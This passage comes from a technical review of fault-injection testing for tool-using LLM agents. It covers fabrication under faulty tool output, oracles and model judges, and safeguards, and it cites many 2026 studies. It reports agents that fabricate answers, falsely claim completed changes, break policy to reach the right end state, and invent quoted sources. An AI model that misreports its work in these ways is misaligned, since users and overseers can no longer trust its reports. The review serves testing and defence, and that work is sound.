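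The rates differ even more between faults. Truncated data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, while a locked database, which produces an explicit error, led to it in 6.1%. In one run, the agent received half of the rows, added them up correctly, and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the right answer was $48,750.

The researchers call the mechanism "silent ingestion". The agent accepts faulty data at the first encounter, without retrying or commenting, and bases its answer on that data. They contrast this with another plausible explanation, that an agent fabricates because it has retried repeatedly, filled its context with confusing messages and is running out of steps.

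The first piece of evidence is a count of retries under permanent faults. Agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs when they repeated a visibly failing call at most once, but in only 7.0% when they repeated it three or more times. This is weaker support for silent ingestion than it looks, because the comparison mixes different faults. A call that returns truncated data never visibly fails, so all of those runs fall in the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. For refused permissions and failed logins, where the agent does see an error, the rate stays between 11% and 15% however often the agent retries. The figures are still evidence against the idea that retries cause fabrication, but they do not show that retrying prevents it.

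When the data were truncated or malformed, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Most agents evidently did not treat the faulty data as a reason to repeat the call. Repeating it would not have helped directly, because the injector returned the same data each time.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that varied only the content of the tool's reply. The fault hit the same call in the same 27 tasks, and the tool returned partial data, an empty result or a statement that the data were unavailable. Fabrication rates were 35.2%, about 20% and 16.0%, respectively. Since everything else was the same, misleading content must account for the 19-point difference between partial data and the explicit statement. The remaining 16% needs another explanation, because those agents were told the data were unavailable and still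 made something up. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) claims that agents that learn of a tool failure report it honestly, and that fabrication comes largely from failures that are not stated anywhere in the input. Kaynar and colleagues' results agree with the second part of that claim but not entirely with the first.

### Whether reasoning helps

The studies appear to contradict each other about reasoning models. In Kraishan's matched pairs, the reasoning model treated the result of a faulty call as a problem less often than the non-reasoning model, by 9.3 percentage points on average, but was 10.4 points more likely to change its next action. The two models reached the right end state about equally often. The difference in how often they treated faulty results as problems was clearest for Qwen, at 67.5% for the reasoning model and 84.0% for the non-reasoning one. It was small and uncertain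 for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

Kaynar and colleagues found the reverse when they stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning. The share of correct answers did not change, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% when the data were truncated. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning helped. The larger Qwen3 model adopted plausible false search results 75.7% of the time without reasoning and 57.7% with it, and the smaller Qwen3 model improved by about as much.

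The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Kraishan counted an agent as noticing a problem only if it mentioned the problem in what it wrote, and Yang and colleagues' reasoning traces show that agents often notice problems without mentioning them. Kraishan's comparison also pools all four faults, three of which are loud. The most likely explanation is that reasoning makes agents somewhat less likely to use false values but no more likely to tell the user about them. Three pairs of models are too few to settle the question.

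### When later steps depend on the false value

Kraishan's agents usually reached the right end state after receiving a wrong value, but those tested by Zhu and colleagues almost never did. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks in which each tool's output feeds the next tool. For example, an agent might have to look up a share price, convert it into euros and send the result to someone. If the agent accepts a false price, the error carries through to the end. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the nine models completed under the standard prompt.

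| Model | No fault | Brief loud fault | Permanent loud fault | Brief quiet fault | Permanent quiet fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

The most striking column is the one for brief quiet faults. These faults affect only the first call, so an agent could get the true value by calling the same tool again, but very few did so and went on to finish the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed best of the nine models when there were no faults, but it completed fewer tasks than MiniMax-M2.7 under brief quiet faults. Not every failure in these columns is silent, since the completion rate does not distinguish an agent that sends a false price from one that gives up. The low figures still show how much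 task design matters. A team whose test tasks never use the returned values will get results like Kraishan's and may conclude that wrong values are harmless.

### When the tool overrides what the model knows

An agent that calls a search engine because it does not know the answer has little reason to doubt the reply. To account for this, Yang and colleagues first asked each model the same questions three times without tools. Their "override rate" is the adoption rate on questions the model answered correctly in at least two of those attempts. The figures below are averages over the 14 models for tests with plausible false values.

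| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without help, but after false search results, several answered Albert II, the name of a monkey. The search figures should be read with some caution because many of the questions concern facts that change, such as who holds an office, and for those an agent should trust fresh search results over its memory. But the override rate was 53.9% even for facts that never change.

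Errors from several tools add up. Six of the models worked on 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it. They solved more than 98% of the tasks when both tools returned correct values and between 20% and 26% when both returned false ones.

If false results can displace correct knowledge, an agent might do better with no results at all. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only what the tool returned and keeping the prompt, the available actions and the number of steps the same. The tests used HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages), FEVER (claims to verify) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). HotpotQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

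| Test and model | True results | No results | False results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The false search results were paragraphs from the wrong pages. Passages on the right topic that did not contain the answer did almost as much damage. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 on HotpotQA when given them. The harm depended on the false results continuing after the first search. When only the first search returned false results, the same model scored 39.1, compared with 22.3 without any search results.

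These are old models, and a low score again does not mean that every failure was silent. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps when the search results were false, so it may often have run out of steps while still looking for the answer. The comparison is still useful for test design. A team that runs its agent only with working and broken tools learns how much the fault lowers the agent's score. If the team also runs the agent with a tool that returns nothing, it can tell whether the harness should switch off a tool that has become unreliable.

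### Damage without any fault

The experiments described so far involved deliberate falsification. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage models do during ordinary editing, when nothing has been falsified. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 kinds of work, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and sheet music.

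In such a test, it is hard to know what a correctly edited document should look like. The researchers avoided this problem by using pairs of edits that cancel each other out. In one pair, the model splits a nonprofit's accounts into a separate file for each expense category, then, in a new session, merges the files back into one, ordered by date. If both edits are perfect, the result is the original document, so a program only has to compare the two. Ten such round trips make 20 interactions, each starting from the previous one's output.

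The comparison has to ignore harmless differences, so the researchers wrote a separate program for each kind of document. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, the steps and the tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not.

After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. These three frontier models of early 2026 lost about 25% on average, compared with about 50% across all 19 models. The damage comes mostly in sudden drops rather than at a steady 1.4% per interaction, the rate that would bring a score down to 75%. Round trips that lose at least ten points at once account for more than 80% of the loss in each of the three leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such collapse in 38% of its runs. A user who stopped checking after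 a few good edits could easily miss a collapse. Weaker models mostly delete content, which a reader may notice from the length, while frontier models mostly introduce errors into content they keep.

The 25% is not a rate of silent corruption as defined here, because the score compares documents and does not record whether the model warned anyone. It is also an average over very different kinds of work. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code with almost no loss, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. The score can also miss errors, because the return edit may undo a mistake made in the forward edit.

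The main experiment also involved no tools. The model read the documents and wrote out new versions. When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a harness with tools for files and code, the models' scores fell by an average of 6 points, even though tools let a model change one line and leave the rest alone. The two newest, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lost only about 3 points each. The researchers note that their harness was basic, so a well-built commercial one may do better.

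The result mainly shows that fault injection tests need a baseline. If a tester injects a timeout and then finds an error in the document, the timeout may not have caused it.

### The content of the fault or the capability of the model

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their data, the fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8%. Both shares are small, and a different set of models could reverse the order. The study tested nine fault types but only four models, so the faults had more room to differ.

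Experiments that vary only the content are more convincing, and they all indicate that agents check what tools return mostly for whether it looks right. One is Kaynar and colleagues' own test with partial and missing data. In another, Yang and colleagues found that models adopted a plausible false search result 68.0% of the time, an invented name or implausible number 36.9% of the time, and an answer to a completely different question 12.6% of the time. In the code test, models adopted 56.3% of false results that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign.

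Capability matters too, but a model's skill at the task is a poor guide to how often it accepts false results. Without tools, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano each answered about 94% of Yang and colleagues' arithmetic problems correctly. When the code tool returned plausible false results, Gemini adopted 8.3% of them and GPT-5.4 nano 60.4%. Since both could do the arithmetic, the difference lay in how readily they accepted the tool's output. Zhu and colleagues report a similar pattern across model sizes in ToolMaze, where fault tolerance improves with size 3.66 times more slowly than basic task performance.

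*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) argues that stronger models defer to tools more. Its agents sorted research papers by subject with the help of a small trained predictor. The agents' answers matched the predictor's in about 60% of cases with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 98% with a 7-billion-parameter one. This is weak support for the general claim. The smaller model was less accurate than the predictor, so its disagreements with it look more like mistakes than healthy skepticism, and even the larger model is tiny by 2026 standards.

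The effect of a tool's response also depends on the model's capability. In Kaynar and colleagues' content test, Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% of runs when the tool returned partial data and 33% when it returned an explicit refusal, so the type of response made little difference. DeepSeek-V4, a far stronger model, fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data but in none with an explicit refusal. If other models improve in the same way, quiet faults such as partial data will cause a growing share of the remaining failures, and tests built mainly from timeouts and error codes will find fewer failures.

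The little evidence on newer models does not suggest that the problem has gone away. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 questions with plausible but false search results. The models adopted 49% to 59% of the false answers they received, and 33% to 40% on questions they had answered correctly without tools. The newest models in any of these studies are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, which Dip and colleagues tested on their catalog. These models gave wrong counts in 70.2% of faulted runs on average, only slightly better than the 74.0% for seven models with downloadable weights. That test is unusually hard because only an extra query can expose the fault.

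None of these studies tested the flagship models that the leading companies released in the autumn of 2026, so those models' rates of silent corruption are unknown. Models have improved quickly at editing. GPT-4o scored 14.7% on DELEGATE-52, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5%. The results on false tool values show no comparable improvement so far. A team that moves to a newer model should therefore measure its rate of silent corruption again rather than assume that a better score on ordinary tasks means a lower rate.

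## Deciding whether a test run failed

After a fault fires, testers need an oracle, which is a rule, program, model or person that decides whether the run failed. Agent tests mainly use five kinds of oracle, and any of them can pass a bad run or fail a good one. The examples again use the flight agent.

| Oracle | What it examines | A bad run it can pass | A good run it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
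| Final state | The stored data after the run | The agent books the right flight but tells the customer the wrong time | The agent books an equally suitable flight that the tester did not think of |
| Known answer | The agent's answer | The agent guesses correctly without looking anything up | The answer key is wrong or out of date |
| Clean run | The final state, compared with a run by the same agent without the fault | Both runs book the same wrong flight | The two runs differ for reasons unrelated to the fault |
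| Model as judge | Part or all of the trajectory | The agent confidently confirms a change that never happened | The judge dislikes a reply that is in fact correct |
| Person | Part or all of the trajectory | A stored value looks right on screen but has the wrong data type | The reviewer misreads the airline's policy |

### The final state

A state check compares the database after the run with the one a correct solution would leave. It is popular for customer-service agents because the agent's claims cannot affect the result. τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark with the simulated airline, uses such a check and can also look for required tool calls or required text in the agent's messages.

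The best-known weakness of the database comparison is that it can reward an agent for doing nothing. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, so the correct solution leaves the database unchanged. *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 such airline tasks in τ²-bench, and an agent that does nothing passes the comparison on all of them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) had already marked down the original τ-bench for the same problem. Fault injection makes the problem worse, because an agent that gives up after a timeout leaves the database in the same state as one that correctly refuses. A team can find these tasks by running an agent that does nothing, then add another check to each task it passes.

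State checks can also be too strict. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks and found that 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%) were wrong. In τ²-bench, 11 of 112 verdicts were wrong; eight failed correct runs and three passed incorrect ones. In the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which also compares stored data, 40 of 200 were wrong. Some of these runs failed because of punctuation or fields unrelated to the task.

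A test can compare only the relevant fields, but it must compare them exactly. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes a run in which an agent updating a mail account stored the text "False" where the database needed the Boolean value false. The agent reported success, and the setting looked right to the user. Only a check that compared data types found the error.

A state check cannot show how the agent reached the final state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a task that an agent completes by breaking the rules, for example by paying the right refund without checking that the customer is entitled to it. A state check also does not cover what the agent tells the customer, which is a serious gap in a test for silent corruption.

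### Known answers

Comparing the agent's answer with a key closes that gap if the key is right. In one τ²-bench task that Vaghasiya and colleagues examined, the customer cancels two reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. The key listed $1,628, which included the flights the customer was cancelling, so the run failed even though every booking was correct.

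Mistakes like this are fairly common. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 16 of them the agent had done the task, and in 7 the task was impossible, for example because it asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. These 23 runs are 15.3% of the sample. The rate was 21.7% for WebArena, which scores runs partly by matching text, and zero for WorkArena, which checks specific fields in business records. Because the sample contained only recorded failures, we can't tell from it how many recorded successes were wrong.

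A broken agent can also give correct answers. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a service at the chip maker Infineon that extracts values from component datasheets. A formatting setting had silently disabled one model's tool calls, so it never opened a datasheet. It still gave the right values, and it invented the passages it quoted as sources. These runs passed the comparison with the answer key, and a person discovered the problem by reading the log of tool calls.

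### The agent's own clean run

Kraishan counted a faulted run as recovered if its final state fully matched that of the same model's clean run, without using an answer key. This avoids blaming the fault for failures on tasks that the model cannot do anyway. However, a model that books the same wrong flight in both runs also counts as having recovered.

The bigger difficulty is that two clean runs failed to match 36.7% of the time. When one of the runs had a timeout, the rate was 40.4%. A tester who treated one clean run as the correct result would blame the timeout for all of those mismatches, but the difference between the two rates is only 3.7 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance.

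The baseline also varies by model. Two clean runs matched 84.4% of the time for the non-reasoning version of Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 41.7% of the time for three of the other five models. For those three, two runs usually differ even when nothing has gone wrong. Each model therefore needs its own set of repeated clean runs, and only a difference between the mismatch rate for clean runs and the rate for runs with injected faults is evidence of harm.

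*SSCBench* instead uses clean runs to filter tasks, injecting a fault only into those the agent has already solved without one. This removes tasks the agent can't solve, but keeps any it solved by luck.

### A model as judge

Language models can assess free text that a simple program cannot, but their reliability depends on the information they are given. When Kaynar and colleagues gave model judges the correct answer for comparison, the verdicts were consistent. An early version of their safeguard asked a model, without giving it the correct answer, whether a response was invented. Of the 118 responses this judge rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were right.

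Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five models as judges of false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the database check fails. The judges read τ²-bench trajectories under several prompts. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. The best score was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1, and giving the judges the full task specification did not improve on it. The judges also tended to rate false successes as more complete than honest failures, apparently because the agents sounded confident.

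These results probably make judges look worse than they are. Advani treats the database check as ground truth, so when the check wrongly fails a correct run, a judge that calls the run correct is marked wrong. In the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, τ²-bench wrongly failed 8 of 112 runs, or 7%. The check failed about 22% of Advani's airline and retail runs. If the 7% applied there too, nearly a third of those failures would be errors by the check. This estimate is rough because the audit covered only one model, which was not among Advani's. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also old. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 90.9% accuracy against human labels for its best judge.

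A cheaper option is a statistical classifier trained on the wording of past runs. Advani's classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa.

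Model judges can also be inconsistent. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, a benchmark graded by a model, 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of this spread comes from the agent, but the judge adds to it by writing new grading criteria every time. A team can avoid that source of noise by fixing the criteria in advance, and can measure the judge's remaining inconsistency by having it grade the same saved trajectories several times.

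### How well judges agree

Raw agreement is a misleading measure when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two judges each fail 5% of runs at random. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of runs although neither has read anything. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two random judges get κ = 0, and judges who always agree get κ = 1.

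Kaynar and colleagues had two Claude models classify the same 216 runs in two ways. When the models sorted runs by behavior, with categories such as "retry loop" and "fabrication", they agreed on 67% of runs (κ = 0.58). When they compared the answers with the known truth and chose between correct, fabricated and honest failure, they agreed on 94%. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 33% agreement on the second question, so

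κ = (0.94 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.91.

Kraishan ran into the same problem when comparing a model's labels with a person's. The first scheme had three categories: the agent did not react to the faulty result, acknowledged a problem, or noticed something odd and explained it away. The two sets of labels differed on 32 of 92 trials (κ = 0.47). In 19 of the 32, the person's label was "acknowledged" and the model's was "explained away". Merging those two categories left 13 disagreements and raised κ to 0.69. However, the merged category no longer separates an agent that acknowledges a problem from one that explains away a wrong value and is therefore close to silent corruption.

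Reviewers can still make fine distinctions reliably if the definitions are precise. *SSCBench* gave three reviewers a written description of each fault and of what would contradict it. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the agent had adopted the false value (multi-rater κ = 0.97).

High agreement among judges does not prove that they are right, since they may make the same mistakes. The study of mobile agents found runs that at least four of its five judging methods got wrong, so a majority vote would get them wrong too.

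Human review is the usual standard for checking the other oracles, but it is slow. The experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit needed 10.8 minutes per task. At that pace, reviewing Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 faulted runs would take about 380 hours. Dong and colleagues reduced the human work by having two models from different companies label all 150 runs. People then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and a sample of 30 on which they agreed. Reviewing that sample is the only way to find mistakes that both models made.

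### Whether the agent ignored the evidence

When an agent uses a false value, it is tempting to say that it ignored evidence to the contrary. *SSCBench* examines what a tester must show before saying so. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent can ignore evidence only if the evidence has reached it, in a message or tool result that the model can read.
2. The evidence must arrive before the agent uses the false value. Later evidence may lead to a correction, but it could not have prevented the mistake.
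3. The agent chooses its own tool calls. Two runs of the same task with the same fault can therefore differ in whether and when the evidence arrives.
4. So the tester must establish the order of events in each run. It is not enough that the agent could have checked.
5. The rate at which agents ignore evidence must come only from runs in which the evidence arrived in time.

Three points in time define the order of events. T_E is when the evidence against the false value is complete and visible to the model. T_S is when the agent first uses the affected fact, correctly or not, in a message or a tool call. T_U is when the agent first treats the false value as true. An agent that says "the tool reports success, but let me check" has reached T_S but not T_U. The benchmark sorts runs by T_S because T_S can exist even in runs that have no T_U.

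The evidence used to decide whether a test run failed must meet five conditions. In one fault, the write without effect, the tool confirms a flight change that the injector has blocked.

| Condition | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative as the one that gave the false value | The airline's own reservation record qualifies |
| Entity | It concerns the same thing | It must be this reservation, not another one by the same customer |
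| Scope | It concerns the same state or request | The agent must read the record after the attempted change, since the old flights were correct before it |
| Independence | The injector has not altered it to fit the false value | The record still shows the old flights |
| Sufficiency | It contradicts the false value, given what the agent already knows | The agent knows which flights it requested and can see that they are missing |

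An agent can make the same false statement to a customer in two runs but ignore the evidence in only one of them. In the first run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed and only then reads the reservation. In the second, it tells the customer the same thing after reading the reservation, which still shows the old flights.

*SSCBench* includes 141 runs with this fault in its main analysis, and the agent adopted the false report of success in 101 of them (72%). The evidence arrived before first use in 17 of those 101 runs, after first use in 27 and never in 57, so only 17 runs support the claim that the agent ignored the evidence. This table, calculated from the published percentages, shows when the evidence arrived in all 141 runs.

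| Model | Runs | Before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |

Agents adopted the false report in 17 of the 57 runs in which they saw the evidence in time (30%), and in all 84 of the others. This does not prove that seeing the evidence caused the difference, because the models that reread the reservation may also be more careful in other ways. Models can also fail in different ways. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the false report every time, but it never looked at the reservation again, so these runs cannot show what it would have done with the evidence.

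All 101 runs count as failures. A harness that rereads the reservation before the agent confirms a change would address the 84 in which the agent had not checked it. The other 17 need a different remedy, because the agent had already seen the old flights.

Small details of the interface can also affect whether agents look. In a separate comparison of 115 pairs of runs, agents reread the reservation in 61 runs when the interface gave a cue to do so, and removing the cue cut this to 18. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

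Blaming the agent is fully justified for another of the benchmark's faults. The injector changed the return date of a round trip so that it conflicted with the outbound flight, which appeared in the same tool result. The agent could have noticed the conflict from the start, but it adopted the false date in all 149 runs.

When an agent sees the evidence also affects what counts as recovery. After a blocked write, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late had stopped making the false claim by the end of the run. Of the 17 that saw it in time but relied on the report anyway, 14 were still making the claim at the end. An oracle that checks only the last message would pass most of the late group, even though the customer had already received false information and may have acted on it.

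### Finding these events automatically

People cannot label every run in a pipeline, so *SSCBench* also tested automated methods on 120 faulted runs that its reviewers had labeled. A language model that read the trajectory, the tool descriptions and the policy scored 0.64 on F1, a measure that combines the share of adoptions a method finds with the share of its flags that are right. The model scored 0.82 when it was also given a description of the fault and the evidence against it. AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing agent failures, also scored 0.82 with this information.

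These scores are less impressive than they look. Agents had adopted the false value in 88 of the 120 runs, so a program that flagged every run would score

2 × 88 / (2 × 88 + 32) ≈ 0.85.

None of the methods tested on all 120 runs did better. They seem to have detected the fault rather than the agent's reliance on it. The judge with the fault description flagged 16 of the 20 runs it assessed in which the agent had *not* adopted the false value, compared with 5 of 32 clean runs.

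The methods were even worse at finding the moment of first reliance. The judge with the fault description found the exact step in 49% of adopted runs, and AgentRx did in 51%. AgentRx also found only 9% of the adoptions in runs where the evidence never arrived. This is a serious weakness because silent corruption typically leaves no visible contradiction in the trajectory.

The benchmark's own labeling procedure did much better, matching the reviewers on adoption in 111 of 120 runs. It extracts every later mention of the affected fact, then interprets each one using the description of the fault. A team that injects its own faults always has that description, so it should build its oracle around the description instead of asking a general-purpose judge what went wrong.

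### Planting known failures

Testers can also apply Harlan Mills's idea of seeding errors to oracles, by damaging correct runs in known ways and counting how many the oracle catches. Mohammadi (2026) did this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated support desk. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program made 300 faulty ones by changing one step in each, for example by leaving out the eligibility check before a refund.

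Each faulty run has a clean original, so Mohammadi measures a judge more fairly by taking the share of faulty runs it flags and subtracting the share of originals it flags.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Difference between matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, reads only the request and reply | 61.3% | 33.0% | 16.3 points |
| Same model, checks every step | 85.7% | 0% | 82.9 points |
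| 8-billion-parameter model, checks every step | 99.0% | 100% | −1.2 points |

The smallest model has the highest detection rate because it flags nearly everything. The judge that reads only the reply has the same problem, though it is less obvious. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged, so this judge could not detect them, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs and flagged their clean originals just as often.

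The judge checked every step but still missed most of the faults in which an invented promise ended an otherwise correct reply. It caught all 8 cases of a promised voucher but only 1 of 42 cases with other promises.

Once a team knows its judge's error rates, it can correct its results. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that a team should use a judge's measured miss rate to adjust the reported quality and not merely print it alongside. The usual formula is

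true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If a judge catches 80% of failures, flags 10% of correct runs and flags 17% of runs overall, the true failure rate is about (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%. This correction works only if the judge's error rates on real runs are similar to those measured when the judge was tested.

A perfect score on planted failures may mean very little. The detector that Ye and Lin built after the datasheet incident flags a correct answer if the agent never used a tool to navigate the datasheet, or if it navigated but never searched the text or extracted a table. To test the detector, the researchers withheld the navigation tools in 25 runs and the search and table tools in another 25. The detector caught all 50 failures, but it could hardly have missed any, because each one was planted by creating a condition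 the detector checks for. Ye and Lin acknowledge this and call the result recall "by construction".

The more informative test used failures that the rules were not designed for. In 100 further runs, the tools returned either nothing or pages from the wrong datasheet. The agents answered in only 8 of these runs, and every answer was wrong, six because the agent had copied from the wrong document. The rules cannot catch this error, because the agent has used all the right tools.

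Raising no false alarms on clean runs can be equally weak evidence that a checker works. Mohammadi also tested a program that checks eight rules. It raised no false alarms, but the script that produced the clean runs follows those same rules.

Planted failures need checking too, because some of them are harmless. *Veritas* damaged correct solutions to Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in 133 ways. The official tests accepted 44 of the damaged versions. Some of these had lost only printed output or nothing at all, so the tests were right to accept them. Ten others broke a requirement that the tests do not check. A team that did not review the accepted versions would have blamed the tests for all 44.

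Planted failures may also be easier to catch than an agent's own. When Mohammadi let a model run the support desk, the rule checker and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs out of 60. All 13 had stopped too early. The judge that checked every step flagged only 6 of them, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. In seven of the 13, the agent stopped after looking up the order and wrote a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved, a kind of early stop the injector had never produced. Teams should add real failures from their own logs to the planted ones before they rely on a judge's score.

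## Testing safeguards against the same faults

A safeguard is anything a team adds to help an agent cope with faults, such as a line in the prompt, a check on the answer, or harness code that retries a failed call. To find out whether one works, a tester reproduces a failure, adds only the safeguard, injects the same fault again and compares the runs.

| | No fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | Can the agent do the task at all? | Does the fault make it fail? |
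| With the safeguard | Does the safeguard spoil runs that used to succeed? | Does the safeguard prevent the failure? |

Testers can easily forget the clean run with the safeguard. An agent that refuses every request would pass any test for silent corruption, because it never reports a false value. Only a clean run would show that the agent had become useless.

### Confirming a fix

*AgentCheck* automates three of the four parts and leaves out the clean run with the safeguard. Its second run replays the tool responses from the clean run but changes one of them. The developer then adds a safeguard, and a third run changes the same response in the same way. If every check that failed in the second run now passes, the software reports the fix as confirmed.

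In one example, an agent running on Llama-3.3-70B had to validate a cron expression, which tells a computer when to run a job. When the validation tool timed out, the agent reported success anyway. The developers then added a retry to the harness and injected the same timeout. The harness repeated the call, the tool returned the real result, and the agent reported it correctly. The model had not improved, and the timeout never reached it, so a longer outage could cause the agent to invent a result again.

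The developers tried several safeguards on this agent, the weakest of their five agents. The table shows how many of ten scenarios the agent passed for each fault.

| Fault | No safeguard | Retry | Format check | Scan for hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Stale value | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
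| Conflicting values | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Retrying appears to fix the three loud faults completely, partly because *AgentCheck* alters only one call, so the next call to the same tool gets the real response. That is realistic for a brief timeout, but a permission refusal would normally recur on a second attempt.

Some of the other differences are probably due to chance. A scan for hidden instructions does nothing about server errors, yet the agent passed all 10 scenarios with the scan and 5 without it. In the developers' separate comparison of five agents, the same agent passed 8 of the 10 with no safeguard. A confirmed fix can also be due to chance. If an agent fails half the time under some fault, a useless safeguard will appear to fix a reproduced failure about half the time, so each part of the comparison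 needs repeated runs. The developers describe a confirmed fix as evidence about one fault in one scenario.

None of these safeguards helps much against the quiet faults. In one stale-value scenario, the user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of about 1.43 billion. The tool's response includes the year, but three of the five agents presented the old figure as current. A rule that compares the year in the response with today's date might catch the error.

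*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* measures what a harness gains by matching the remedy to the fault. Its software retries after a timeout, repairs a malformed argument and fetches new data when the old data are stale. With one recovery attempt allowed, it completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for retrying after every fault and 88.2% for replanning the whole task. The main experiment used simulated tools and no live language model. The gap also depends on the mix of faults, and plain retrying should do just as well if every fault is a brief timeout.

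### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the prompt. Kraishan told agents to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected, and ran 480 trials with this instruction on the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. The share of faults that the agents treated as a problem rose by 0.6 percentage points for the non-reasoning version and 2.5 for the reasoning version, both well within chance. For wrong values, the share fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. Each of these last two percentages is based on only about 95 trials, so the experiment could have missed a real gain of ten points, but nothing in the results suggests one.

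An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, each with the output of a broken calculator. Some prompts included a disclaimer that the tool can sometimes give incorrect answers and asked the model to check the output. In a separate test, half of the calculator's outputs were correct and the models only had to accept or reject each one. The table shows the percentage of correct responses when the models answered without reasoning first.

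| Model | Solving, tool always wrong: no disclaimer | Disclaimer | Accept or reject, tool wrong half the time: no disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
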